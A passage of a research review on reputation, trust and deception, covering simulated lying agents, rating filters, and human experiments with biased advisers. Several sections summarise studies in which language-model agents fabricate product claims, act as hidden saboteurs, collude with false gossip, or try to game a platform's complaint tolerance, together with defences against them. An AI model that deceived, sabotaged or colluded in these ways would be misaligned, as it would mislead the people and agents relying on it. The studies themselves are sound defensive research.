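| Trusting | 4.5 | 30% | 2.6 |

When the critical receiver hears the first boast, its surprise test multiplies *R* by 364. Once the same boast fills most of the list, κ has grown in proportion to the surprise, so *s*/κ is √π however extreme the boast is, and the test multiplies *R* by only 1.6. The critical receiver is then hardly better protected than an uncritical one.

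The sceptic is the most vulnerable because its scale stretches furthest. If its opinion softened to the blank one that the neutral receiver started with, while κ was still 15.2, the next boast would have a surprise of only 5.9, and the sceptic would consider it 94% likely to be honest. The neutral receiver, with the same opinion but an unstretched scale, considered its first boast 6% likely to be honest.

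The propagandist's reputation with all three receivers later collapsed again, because the repeated boast eventually contained nothing new and the receivers still counted most repetitions as lies. Enßlin and colleagues note that the propagandist would have had to keep increasing its claim to prevent this.

In the next setup, the receivers honestly told each other what they thought of the propagandist after each boast. Honest messages with low surprise can keep κ from stretching. This exchange protected the neutral and trusting receivers, which came to trust each other and distrust the propagandist. But the sceptic and the other two lost trust in one another, and the sceptic accepted the propaganda even more than it had alone, because the others' differing opinions had stretched its κ further.

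In the last version, the sceptic was smart. Its opinion varied for a while, and at one point its average estimate of the propagandist's honesty was about 0.88. But the distribution behind that average had peaks at both ends, meaning the sceptic thought the propagandist was either very honest or very dishonest. It eventually settled on dishonest and persuaded the other two. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that modelling a speaker's beliefs and aims protects a receiver, but it comes from one scenario with a propagandist that never changed its message.

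### One hundred runs with different liars

The sender strategies have better statistical support. Enßlin and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each of six strategies used by the least honest of three agents. The other two were ordinary agents, with critical receiver strategies and honesties of 0.80 and 0.97.

| Liar's strategy | What it does | Its reputation with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Lies at a fixed rate | 0.20 on average |
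| Deceptive | Always lies | 0.40 on average |
| Clever | Always lies and is smart | About 0.40 on average |
| Manipulative | As clever, but flatters its partners and seeks out the least trusted agents | Highest average of the six |
| Dominant | As clever, but talks mostly about itself to the most trusted agents | No higher than clever on average, but most often above 0.95 |
| Destructive | As clever, but attacks its enemies to the most trusted agents and never blushes | About 0.45 on average |

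An agent that always lied had twice the average reputation of one that sometimes told the truth. It never confessed, so listeners lost one of their two reliable signs. The dominant liar had a reputation above 0.95 ten times as often as the clever one and twice as often as the manipulative one.

It is unclear whether the ordinary liar gained anything by lying. Enßlin and colleagues give its honesty as 0.27 when they introduce the simulations and as 0.14 when they report these statistics, without explaining the difference. The others rated its honesty at 0.20, which is slightly too high if 0.14 is right and too low if 0.27 is right. This problem doesn't arise for the other five strategies because those liars are never honest.

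The most honest agent had the opposite problem. Although its honesty was 0.97, its average reputation was only about 0.65 even when the liar was ordinary, and tended to be close to either 0.93 or 0.33. Enßlin and colleagues call this the Cassandra syndrome, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The surprise test favours the liar because a liar adapts its message to what the listener already thinks, while an honest agent says what it believes, which may contradict the listener. A receiver that discounts surprising claims without considering who benefits from them can end up distrusting its most honest source.

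The only statistical comparison between critical and smart receivers is between the deceptive liar, which is critical, and the clever liar, which is smart and also better at constructing lies. They differ in nothing else. The clever liar less often mistook the honest agents for dishonest ones, and its opinion of itself moved closer to the others' opinion of it. Its reputation barely changed. This suggests a modest benefit from smart reception, but the comparison can't separate that benefit from the effect of better lies.

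Liars were vulnerable to deception too. A dominant liar whose self-praise succeeded heard the others repeat it, which contradicted its own record of constant lying. These surprises could raise its κ a hundredfold. Because agents also use κ to decide how large a lie they can risk, the liar's claims became extreme. Its listeners' κ then rose too, and their own lies grew larger. In some runs this escalation ended only when the liar came to believe its own praise.

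Liars could also help each other without planning to. Enßlin and colleagues added one or two mostly dishonest agents, with honesties of 0.31 and 0.35, and found that the least honest agents' reputations tended to rise and fall together. Dishonest agents befriended each other more easily, and the confusion they created made everyone's lies harder to detect. The special strategies still raised the main liar's reputation in these larger groups, but by less, and the destructive strategy now gave the highest average.

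Some of these results may be artefacts of modelling choices, such as the formula for surprise or the ten-message memory. Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues (2022) later tested one such choice in *Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation* by replacing the compression rule with one that preserved each agent's reputation exactly. The overall patterns stayed similar, but the agents became worse at telling honest messages from lies. The original rule gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1, which seem to matter more for recognising liars than differences in the middle.

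### Fifty agents

Kainz and colleagues also simulated groups of 50 ordinary agents, which used no special strategy to manipulate each other. Their honesty levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The agents preferred partners they already knew and liked, and could address several listeners at once.

An agent's reputation among those it had talked to was usually within 0.1 of its true honesty. Across the whole group, though, agents tended to underrate those with an honesty above about 0.35 and overrate those below it. Some of this error came from a lack of evidence, which leaves opinions near 0.5. But agents also sometimes mistook very honest agents for strong liars, as in the three-agent game. The worst liars hardly ever confessed, so they had better reputations than agents that were honest about 8% of the time.

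A group could also agree on something false. In *Upscaling Reputation Communication Simulations* (Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues, 2022), which used a similar set-up, 22% of agents held opinions that on balance pointed away from the truth, yet only 8% of pairs disagreed on balance. Agents with more contacts tended to be better informed, probably because they heard a wider range of opinions. Agreement among a receiver's sources is therefore weak evidence unless the receiver knows that they formed their opinions independently.

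### What a liar needs to know about its listener

The ordinary liars in these simulations can estimate what a listener believes, but they don't predict how it will react to a particular message. Sigler, Kainz and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Influence of Social Self Perception in a Sociophysical Simulation*, built a sender that does. Before speaking, it creates copies of the listener's mind and tests four messages on them: the truth, what the listener already believes, and versions of that belief shifted up and down. It then picks the message that should give it the best reputation, allowing for the 10% chance of blushing. If the subject is a third agent, it also simulates what that agent might later tell the listener about it.

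Sigler and colleagues placed this sender with two ordinary agents for 300 rounds and repeated the simulation 100 times. It told the truth in about 14% of conversations, but the others rated it honest about half the time. An ordinary agent that lied as often would have ended with a reputation close to its true honesty.

One of the sender's tricks exploits the receivers' reasoning about motives. Because receivers believe every confession, the sender can invent one that rates itself slightly below the receiver's current opinion of it. The confession's content lowers that opinion a little, but the receiver also counts the confession as an honest statement, which can raise the opinion by more. Like the senders that simulated their receivers in the ultimatum game, this sender benefits from knowing exactly which inference the receiver will make.

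The strategy worked much better when the sender knew what the other agents believed. In a game with only one other agent, the sender could track that agent's beliefs exactly and always reached the top reputation. With more agents, it was often wrong about their beliefs. Its lies then didn't work as intended, and in some runs the others exposed it and its reputation collapsed.

The 50-agent simulations suggest that being hard to read protects a receiver even against ordinary liars. Kainz and colleagues found that the very dishonest and the very honest agents were the best informed, and that agents whose honesty the others badly misjudged tended to be better informed. They explain that a liar builds its message around what it thinks the listener believes, so if it is wrong about that, the lie is more surprising and easier to detect. Dishonest agents are hard to read because they rarely reveal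 their real opinions. Honest agents reveal theirs all the time, so they are protected only when the others don't believe them. In that case, they know more than most of the group but can't pass their knowledge on.

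## Simulated ratings, markets and agent groups with false reports

In the rating systems that Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) survey, buyers and sellers rate each other, and the combined ratings help others decide whether to deal with them. But raters may have a motive to mislead. Friends can praise a bad seller, rivals can criticise a good one, and buyers can give five stars in the hope of getting five back. Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite a study of eBay which found that almost all ratings were positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also highly correlated, which suggests that people returned favours and retaliated.

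Agents in the reputation game never learned whether a report was true, but buyers can check raters' reports against the things they buy.

### Counting ratings and filtering them

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed scoring a seller with the formula that the reputation game later used for honesty. A seller with 18 good ratings and 2 bad ones scores (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 0.86. A naive receiver counts every rating as if it came from the receiver's own purchase.

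A long clean record can hide recent cheating. After 100 good sales and then 10 bad ones, a seller still scores 0.90. Many systems therefore give old ratings less weight. If each new sale cuts the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the same seller's score drops to 0.37, but 10 more good sales raise it to 0.73.

In 2005, Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska published a filter for unfair ratings. It treats each rater's ratings of a seller as a small sample and calculates the range of overall scores that would be plausible given that sample. If the seller's overall score falls outside this range, the filter drops the rater, recalculates the score and repeats the process.

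Suppose a seller delivers good products 30% of the time, and ten raters have each bought from it ten times. Honest raters report 3 good sales out of 10, and liars report 10 out of 10. If the filter drops a rater when the overall score falls in the bottom or top 1% of that rater's range, the seller's score changes as follows.

| Liars among the ten raters | Score without the filter | Score with the filter |
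|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The filter drops raters who disagree with the group, but disagreement is evidence of lying only if most of the group is honest. With six liars, the honest raters disagree with the majority, so the filter drops them, and the receiver ends up worse off than if it had believed everyone.

### Checking a witness against one's own experience

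A receiver can avoid relying on the majority by using TRAVOS, a method that Teacy, Patel, Jennings and Luck published in 2006. The receiver judges each witness by how well that witness's past reports matched what the receiver later experienced.

For example, a buyer has had 1 good sale and 3 bad ones with a seller, for a score of 0.33. A witness reports 18 good sales and 2 bad ones, a score of 0.86, which lies in the top fifth of the scale. The buyer looks back at other sellers to which this witness gave a score in the top fifth, and counts how its own purchases from them went. From these counts it calculates ρ, the probability that sellers the witness rates this highly really do belong in the top fifth. It then moves the mean and standard deviation of the witness's report towards those of complete ignorance, which are 0.5 and 0.289:

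$$\text{mean}' = 0.5 + \rho\,(\text{mean}-0.5), \qquad \text{sd}' = 0.289 + \rho\,(\text{sd}-0.289).$$

Finally, the buyer converts the result back into counts of good and bad sales and adds them to its own.

| Buyer's purchases after the witness's earlier high scores | ρ | Sales' worth of evidence left, out of 20 | Buyer's new score for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 0 bad | 0.91 | 14.1 | 0.72 |
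| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.38 | 2.5 | 0.46 |
| 5 good, 5 bad | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| None | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

A naive buyer would add all 20 sales and arrive at 0.77, whoever the witness was.

This discount works even if most witnesses lie, because the buyer judges each one separately. But a witness can still mislead the buyer by giving ten accurate recommendations and then a false one, which raises the buyer's score from 0.33 to 0.72. Enemies exploited the same weakness in Sobel's game. The last two rows show that an exposed liar also gains by coming back under a new name, since buyers give a stranger's report about 20 times as much weight as a known liar's.

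The discount also requires experience that new buyers don't have. A recent version of the idea for teams of language models shows how much this matters. In Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, each agent keeps its own ratings of its teammates and also asks others for theirs. It tests each second-hand rating by dividing the gap between that rating and its own by their combined uncertainty:

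$$\frac{|\text{mean of the report} - \text{mean of own belief}|}{\sqrt{\text{variance of the report} + \text{variance of own belief}}}$$

If the result reaches a set tolerance, the report counts against the witness. With a tolerance of 2, an agent that has seen 3 good outcomes out of 10 gets 3.6 for a report of 18 out of 20, so it counts that report against the witness. An agent with no experience of its own can never get more than 1.73, so every report passes, and the test does not protect the agents that depend most on second-hand reports.

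Li and colleagues tested the whole system on multiple-choice exam questions. With two truthful agents and three that gave misleading reasoning, the team answered 83.0% correctly with reputations and 33.3% without them. With five truthful agents, the figures were 88.2% and 86.9%. But each agent also had a "watchdog", a language model that checked teammates' messages directly, and the teams without reputations had no watchdogs either. The adversaries sabotaged the answers, and the researchers did not test false ratings separately, so the result provides little evidence about the filter. One agent working alone scored 81.7%, which suggests that the defended team gained little from teammates once most of them were adversaries.

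### A marketplace that sees only complaints

A marketplace could rate sellers on its buyers' behalf, but it often can't check product claims either. Yang and colleagues simulated such a market, in which language-model merchants invented most of the attributes they added, even when told to be honest. The buyers naively prefer whichever listing advertises more, and the platform discounts the claims for them by lowering a seller's rating, which reduces its sales.

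The platform sees only complaints. Only some misled buyers complain, and a few satisfied buyers complain by mistake. If the platform lowers a seller's reputation in proportion to its complaint rate, it therefore punishes honest sellers too. For instance, suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain, the penalty is three times the complaint rate, and each round a seller regains half the distance to a perfect score. An honest seller's reputation then settles at 0.70, or three and a half stars out of five.

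Yang and colleagues propose a different rule, which they call CARP:

$$\text{penalty} = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D-\tau).$$

Here *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, *D* is its complaint rate, *c* sets the overall strength and τ is the complaint rate the platform forgives. With 5% false complaints, they set τ at 7.5%, so an honest seller normally loses nothing.

The factor 1 + λ*r* makes the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so fewer of the buyers it misleads notice and complain. A fixed penalty would therefore punish trusted sellers less per lie. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, which fits a market where a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no stars as about one with five.

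As an example of the rule, suppose 92% of the buyers misled by a no-star seller complain, and 20% of those misled by a five-star seller do. Each seller misleads 40% of its buyers, and *c* is 1.

| | No stars | Five stars |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate | 39.8% | 11.0% |
| Amount above the tolerance | 32.3% | 3.5% |
| Penalty if severity is fixed | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Penalty under CARP | 0.32 | 0.16 |

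The extra severity makes up only part of the difference, because the fixed tolerance removes a larger share of the complaints against the trusted seller. The extra severity also doesn't penalize lies within the tolerance, so with these numbers a no-star seller could mislead about 3% of its buyers without penalty, and a five-star seller about 17%.

Yang and colleagues scored each policy by adding two kinds of harm: the share of buyers who chose a listing because of false claims, and the share of sales that honest sellers lost to false complaints. CARP did best with all four language models they tried. Their baseline was a platform that ignores complaints, which leaves honest sellers unharmed but lets liars keep selling. They show the combined scores only on a chart, but give figures for honest sellers:

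| Platform's policy | Sales that honest sellers kept |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Fixed penalty | 91% |
| Beta reputation | 96% |
| CARP without the tolerance | 89% |
| CARP | 100% |

Protecting buyers is easier than making sellers honest. When Yang and colleagues applied the penalty and gave sellers only a neutral reminder to review their work, they fabricated about as much as before. Fabrication fell when sellers whose ratings had dropped also received a note telling them to reverse their last change because it was hurting their score and sales. When the note stayed in place for later rounds, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without a lasting note, sellers went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered.

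Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, since sellers that lost nothing by lying kept lying. But the sellers read in the note what had caused their losses, which they mostly hadn't worked out on their own. In the welfare comparison, sellers received such notes under every policy. A real platform couldn't make sellers use them, although a seller that wanted to protect its sales might choose to.

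Dishonest sellers can exploit this tolerance. Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfectly rational seller could stay just below the limit and mislead 2.3% of buyers, or 12.5% if the rate of false complaints quadrupled to 20%. Language models told to try this misjudged the limit. They fabricated 47 to 77% of their added claims and lost their good ratings, though they still misled 24 to 35% of buyers.

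The tolerance is also harder to set than it looks from the formula. The platform uses the sellers with the fewest complaints to estimate the rate of false complaints, assuming that near-honest sellers are the largest group. If most sellers fabricate, that estimate could be too high, and the platform would then forgive some lies. The simulation also leaves out complaints made in bad faith. If 5% of an honest seller's customers complain by mistake and the platform tolerates 7.5%, a rival would need to add complaints from only another 2.5% of customers before the platform began to penalise the seller.

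### Trusted agents that give wrong answers

Developers also use reputations to combine answers from several language models. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how trusted agents can abuse this method. Ten agents have to find the centre of a circle. Seven give the right answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records answer (3, 1). If votes count in proportion to reputation, the wrong answer wins whenever each malicious agent has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest one, even though a simple majority vote would choose the right answer.

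MiniRep therefore checks the current answer as well as the agent's record. A small language model estimates whether each answer is correct, and a separate detector looks for signs of manipulation. The system also measures how much the agents agree. It doesn't treat agents running on the same model as independent sources, so it limits the total weight of each such group. It then combines the answers of the seven agents with the most weight.

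Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and recognising emotions in text. Three of the ten agents were malicious. Depending on the run, they all gave the same wrong answer, supported one wrong conclusion with different arguments, made small changes to honest answers, or behaved well until they had built a reputation. The naive baseline was a majority vote with equal weights. Zhang and colleagues also compared MiniRep with six other methods, including Beta reputation, and reported the best of the seven in each case.

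| Task | MiniRep, no attack | Best alternative, no attack | MiniRep, attacked | Best alternative, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.75% | 59.25% (majority vote) | 61.95% | 54.37% (Beta reputation) |
| Programming | 77.75% | 79.50% (majority vote) | 78.15% | 77.92% (EigenTrust, an older reputation system) |
| Emotions, exact matches | 21.75% | 21.50% (Beta reputation) | 21.16% | 19.59% (Beta reputation) |

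MiniRep has a clear lead only in mathematics, and that lead is as large without an attack as with one, so much of it probably comes from picking better answers in general rather than from resisting deception. In Zhang and colleagues' programming tests against agents that first built up a reputation, MiniRep beat the best alternative by at most 3 percentage points in five of eight set-ups and tied in two.

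The tests also had each agent submit one answer without debating or seeing the others' answers, so a malicious agent could outvote honest agents but couldn't persuade them.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

In a group without a platform or a vote counter, agents can warn each other. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied whether gossip would lead selfish language models to help one another. In the main game, a donor can give up some of its own payoff to give another agent a larger benefit. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never return the favour. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor, which can range from praise to harsh criticism.

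Gossip can make helping worthwhile. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, so a donor that gives up *c* now can expect to receive *b* in the next round, as long as others hear that it helped. If it values the next round at a fraction γ of the present one, helping is worthwhile when γ*b* is at least *c*. Without gossip, nobody else learns what the donor did, so a selfish agent should never help.

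Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under this condition if recipients report truthfully. Recipients have no reason to lie because their payoffs don't depend on what they say. This assumption simplifies the proof but leaves out the motives that make real ratings unreliable. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody helps and the gossip means nothing, much like the one in which receivers ignore cheap talk.

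The baseline agents were identical except that they couldn't gossip. The researchers told all the agents that the game would continue indefinitely, and each was the donor four times.

| Model | Donors that helped, without gossip | Donors that helped, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
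| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick both rose from 0% to 94%. The baseline agents knew nothing about their partners' pasts, so this comparison shows how much having reports helped, but not whether reading them sceptically did.

In a separate test that comes closer to that question, Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that never helped, praised each other and falsely accused honest agents of refusing to help. With most of the models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The more capable models compared the public messages with their own experience, ignored invented criticism and stopped helping the colluders. As with TRAVOS, the protection came from outcomes the agents had seen for themselves.

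When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they told the agents which number was good. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages.

### Identifying a saboteur without reaching a deal

Knowing which agent to distrust doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated over a project, and a proposal passed if at least four accepted it. One agent had a secret goal of making every negotiation fail, but it had to give plausible reasons for its votes. Every game had at least one deal that all four honest agents could accept, so they never needed the saboteur's vote.

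The same five agents played 20 games in a row with different projects. After each game, they rated one another's trustworthiness, and only these scores carried over to the next game. Some agents applied the Beta formula to their own counts of good and bad behaviour, some followed a fixed list of criteria, and others chose their own criteria. The baseline agents received no scores and no mention of trust.

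Sarker and colleagues focused on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the main setting, two honest agents bargained hard and two were more flexible. By the fifth game, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments. The Beta formula was the most consistent method, with averages of 89.5 to 95.4%. It worked mainly by raising the scores of honest agents. The saboteur's score stayed close to the neutral starting value because agents recorded little evidence against it.

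Yet the scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of deals for either model. Agents also needed instructions on how to use them. In a second setting, with only one hard bargainer, Grok agents reached a deal in 45.5% of games without scores, 35.5% with Beta scores but no instructions, and 68.5% with both.

To test whether the instructions helped only by improving the scores, Sarker and colleagues gave instructed agents the scores that uninstructed agents had formed. With one hard bargainer, the instructions still raised Grok's agreement rate by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the scoring method. Better use of the same scores would therefore have prevented at least 30 to 47% of the failures. Sarker and colleagues define the *trust–agreement gap* as the difference between the best agreement rate a model could reach with its scores, under any instructions, and the rate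 it does reach. The experiment gives only a minimum for this gap because nobody can test every possible instruction. With two hard bargainers, the estimated gains were 3.5 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

Instructions didn't help without accurate scores. When every score was fixed at 0.5, instructed agents reached fewer deals than the baseline in three of four comparisons. Random scores made no significant difference.

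Distrust also led agents to reject more offers that would have benefited them. Sarker and colleagues found that, when an offer was better for the voter than no deal, agents accepted 46 to 58% of offers from proposers they trusted but only 19 to 42% from proposers they distrusted.

Most failed games came close to succeeding. A typical honest proposal would have benefited every honest agent, but one hard bargainer held out for more and voted against it alongside the saboteur. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of the failed games between Gemini agents with trust scores, and in up to 48% of those between Grok agents. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's vote against the deal had made its own vote decisive.

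## Experiments with people who know the sender's motive

Researchers can test how people treat a biased sender by telling participants what the sender stands to gain. Participants bring their own habits to the task, whereas programmers decided how most of the simulated receivers would respond. In these experiments, people usually know which senders to trust less, but they are worse at working out how far to correct a particular claim.

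### Which advisers people trust less

Oktar and colleagues tested their model of vigilance in two preregistered online studies (*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*). In the first, 626 adults in the United States read short scenarios. Some rated a recommended credit card for all 16 combinations of adviser (a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner) and referral bonus ($0, $10, $100 or $1,000). Others judged a house or a medical prescription in the same way.

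Participants also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how good each bonus would be for the adviser. From these ratings, Oktar and colleagues calculated how strongly a rational listener should believe each recommendation. Across the 16 combinations, participants' average answers correlated with the calculated values at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for prescriptions. A larger bonus lowered trust, but less so when the adviser cared about the listener. For individual participants, the mean correlation was lower, at 0.60.

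A much simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from the adviser's benevolence, explained 31.9% of the variation in individual answers, compared with 31.7% for the full model. The full model did better only at predicting how much each increase in the bonus would change an answer.

The second study, with 555 participants, distinguished between the two explanations by making the adviser and the listener share the reward. For example, they would split the referral bonus equally, or a drug company would pay doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Participants trusted the advice more as the reward grew, as the model predicted, whereas someone who always subtracts the incentive would have trusted it less. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with participants' average answers in all three scenarios, while the subtraction rule's correlations were −0.59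 for credit cards, −0.21 for houses and −0.49 for prescriptions. A rule that added the incentive would fit these results but not those of the first study. People therefore didn't apply the same simple rule everywhere, though they may have switched between simple rules.

These correlations show that people ranked the advisers sensibly, but they don't show whether people discounted the advice by the right amount. If participants had adjusted their trust only half as much as the model in every condition, the correlation would still have been 1. The researchers also fitted three of the model's settings to the participants' answers. There was no real card or house, so no answer could turn out to be wrong.

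The results describe people who understood the motive, but a real audience also includes people who misunderstand it or pay little attention. In the second study, the researchers excluded 65 people who did not recognise that a larger reward was better for the adviser, and another 83 who did not see that it would also benefit the listener. Including those who rushed or failed attention checks, they excluded 196 of 751 people, or 26%.

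### How far people correct a biased message

The size of the correction matters more when people play for money. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, had people play a simplified version of Crawford and Sobel's game with a few possible states. Both sides knew the sender's bias. The best equilibrium ranged from complete honesty to messages that conveyed nothing, depending on the size of the bias.

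Senders revealed more, and receivers relied on their messages more, than the most informative equilibrium predicts. Yet both sides earned almost exactly what it predicts, so relying heavily on the messages was not an obvious mistake. Even a perfectly rational receiver should trust senders more if they are more honest than the theory predicts.

Groseclose (2021) reanalysed the data with a test that avoids this problem. A rational receiver's errors should average zero, as the phone buyer's did in Sobel and Crawford's equilibrium. The receiver's average choice should therefore be the same as if it had heard nothing. Cai and Wang's receivers failed this test, because their average choice moved in the direction the senders preferred in every version of the experiment.

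Part of the problem may be that the game is hard. In *Cheap Talk Games*, participants in Taiwan played a similar game with five states and again communicated more than equilibrium predicts, but their behaviour came closer to equilibrium with only three states. People may also exaggerate because the experiments make them communicate in bare numbers. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested this by letting senders write freely. They still exaggerated, and their messages were still more informative than the theory predicts. Free text made the outcomes more efficient, but senders gained more from it than receivers did.

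### What people infer from silence

Receivers also have to interpret what a sender leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin designed a game in which a sender can hide a number but can't lie about it. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, repeated it with 303 people at the University of Nottingham. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either revealed it to two receivers or stayed silent. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Everyone knew these incentives, and receivers never learned the numbers that senders hid.

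In equilibrium, every sender with a number above 1 reveals it, and receivers treat silence as a 1. In the basic version of the experiment, senders revealed 90% of the 5s, 84% of the 4s, 63% of the 3s, 27% of the 2s and 8% of the 1s. When senders stayed silent, their numbers averaged 1.96, but receivers guessed 2.26 on average. Jin, Luca and Martin call this overestimating *strategic naivety*.

The equilibrium answer would have been worse, though. The number of times senders hid each value, combined with the experiment's payoff formula, gives the average earnings for a receiver that always responds to silence with the same guess:

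| Guess after silence | Average points earned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85 |
| 1.5 | 91 |
| 2 | 93 |
| 2.5 | 88 |
| 3 | 79 |

A receiver that assumed the worst would have earned less than one that was somewhat too trusting, because senders made mistakes too. More than a third of senders with a 3 hid it, even though receivers who saw nothing guessed 2.26 on average. A good response to silence depends on what real senders hide, which may differ from what ideal senders would hide.

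Montero and Sheth tried two ways of making receivers more sceptical. In one version, pairs of receivers could discuss each guess for up to a minute. In the other, they presented the sender as a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. Neither version changed the guesses significantly. Receivers who did better on a short reasoning test guessed slightly lower, by about 0.08 for each correct answer.

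### Trusting a sender until the stakes rise

Ettinger and Jehiel tested their theory, in which a sender builds trust to exploit it, in a Paris laboratory. A receiver played 20 periods with one sender. In each period, the sender learned whether a hidden digit was 0 or 1 and reported it truthfully or falsely. The receiver then chose a number between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the digit, and found out whether the sender had lied. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

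One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver was from the truth. In the main version, receivers didn't know what these people earned, only that human senders lied in half of all periods on average.

In the experiment, 28% of human senders told the truth for four periods and lied in the fifth, compared with 14% in equilibrium. They also earned more than equilibrium predicts, with 361 points over the first five periods against 292 for senders who lied sooner.

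In 212 of the 500 games, the receiver reached the fifth period without having seen a lie. The sender was a computer in 100 of these games and a person in about 112, and practically all of the people then lied. The chance of a lie was therefore about 53%, but the receivers' average choice implied an estimate of about 29%, close to their estimate for the fourth period. Later in the game, they overestimated the chance of a lie. A sender who had not lied by the end of the fifth period was almost certainly a computer, but the average estimate never fell below 6%, even after 18 true messages.

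Of the receivers who had seen no lie by the fifth period, 57% had followed the sender more and more closely and kept doing so. Another 24% became more cautious just when the stakes rose. The cautious group's choices would have earned an average of 695 points over the first five periods, compared with 615 for the trusting group, so awareness would have raised earnings by about 13%.

In another version, Ettinger and Jehiel told receivers that human senders gained from misleading them. This information had surprisingly little effect at first. The tactic was still clearly profitable in the first two games, and only 25% of receivers were cautious in the fifth period across all five games. But receivers who knew the motive learned more from being deceived, as the share who were cautious in the last two games suggests:

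| What receivers knew | Not yet deceived in the fifth period of an earlier game | Already deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average lie rate | 3% | 30% |
| Also what senders earned | 17% | 60% |

When receivers knew the sender's motive, the tactic no longer earned significantly more than other strategies from the third game on. The groups are small, but senders and receivers met at random, so warier people are unlikely to have met more deceivers by chance.

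In the version of the game that ended after the fifth period, only 5% of senders used the tactic, fewer than either the usual equilibrium or Ettinger and Jehiel's theory predicts. But the basic pattern also appeared in an online experiment reported in *How to Lie If You Must* (2025), in which senders could build trust with true signals and later exploit it.

### Knowing that a source is misleading, but not what to do

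In the Paris game, receivers could see when a sender had lied. A sender who misleads with true statements is harder to handle, even for someone who knows the sender's motive. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023) tested this in *Inferring the truth from deception* with 798 people, who tried to guess a hidden rectangle on a grid. An information provider marked some points as inside the rectangle and others as outside. The provider couldn't lie but could choose unhelpful points.

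A helpful provider would mark points near the corners of a rectangle, so the learner should draw one that fits tightly around them. A provider who wants the learner to fail might mark points close together in the middle of a large rectangle. According to the researchers' Bayesian model, the learner should then usually draw a rectangle much larger than the area the points cover.

Half the participants read a story that stated the provider's motive. In the unhelpful conditions, the provider earned more the further the guess was from the truth. In one of these conditions, the provider also believed that the learner didn't know about this incentive, and so chose clues to fool a trusting learner. In this condition, 83% of participants who read the story later identified the provider as unhelpful, compared with 5% of those who didn't read it.

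But participants who had read the story still mostly drew small rectangles, even those who had correctly identified how the provider chose the clues. In a second experiment, 804 people saw the true rectangle after every other round. They began to draw larger rectangles, but only as large as would make sense if the clues were random. Many said they hadn't known how to interpret the clues and had guessed.

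Alister and colleagues suggested that people might do better if they first played the provider. They tested this in their 2026 study, but it did not remove what they call a *helpful bias*, the assumption that a source means to help. People who had been providers found the bias especially hard to set aside when the clues were random.

### Disclosure can change the advice

In most of these experiments, the researchers controlled what the receiver knew about the sender's motive. In practice, the law often requires advisers to disclose their own conflicts of interest, and doing so may change the advice they give. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Estimators saw a jar only briefly and from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely and suggest a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others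 when the estimator guessed high.

Advisers inflated their suggestions more when estimators knew about the conflict of interest. Estimators discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra inflation, so their estimates were worse than when they did not know about the conflict. Game theory predicts some of the extra inflation, since a sender who expects a discount has reason to exaggerate more. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore proposed that advisers may also feel free to exaggerate once the listener has had fair warning.

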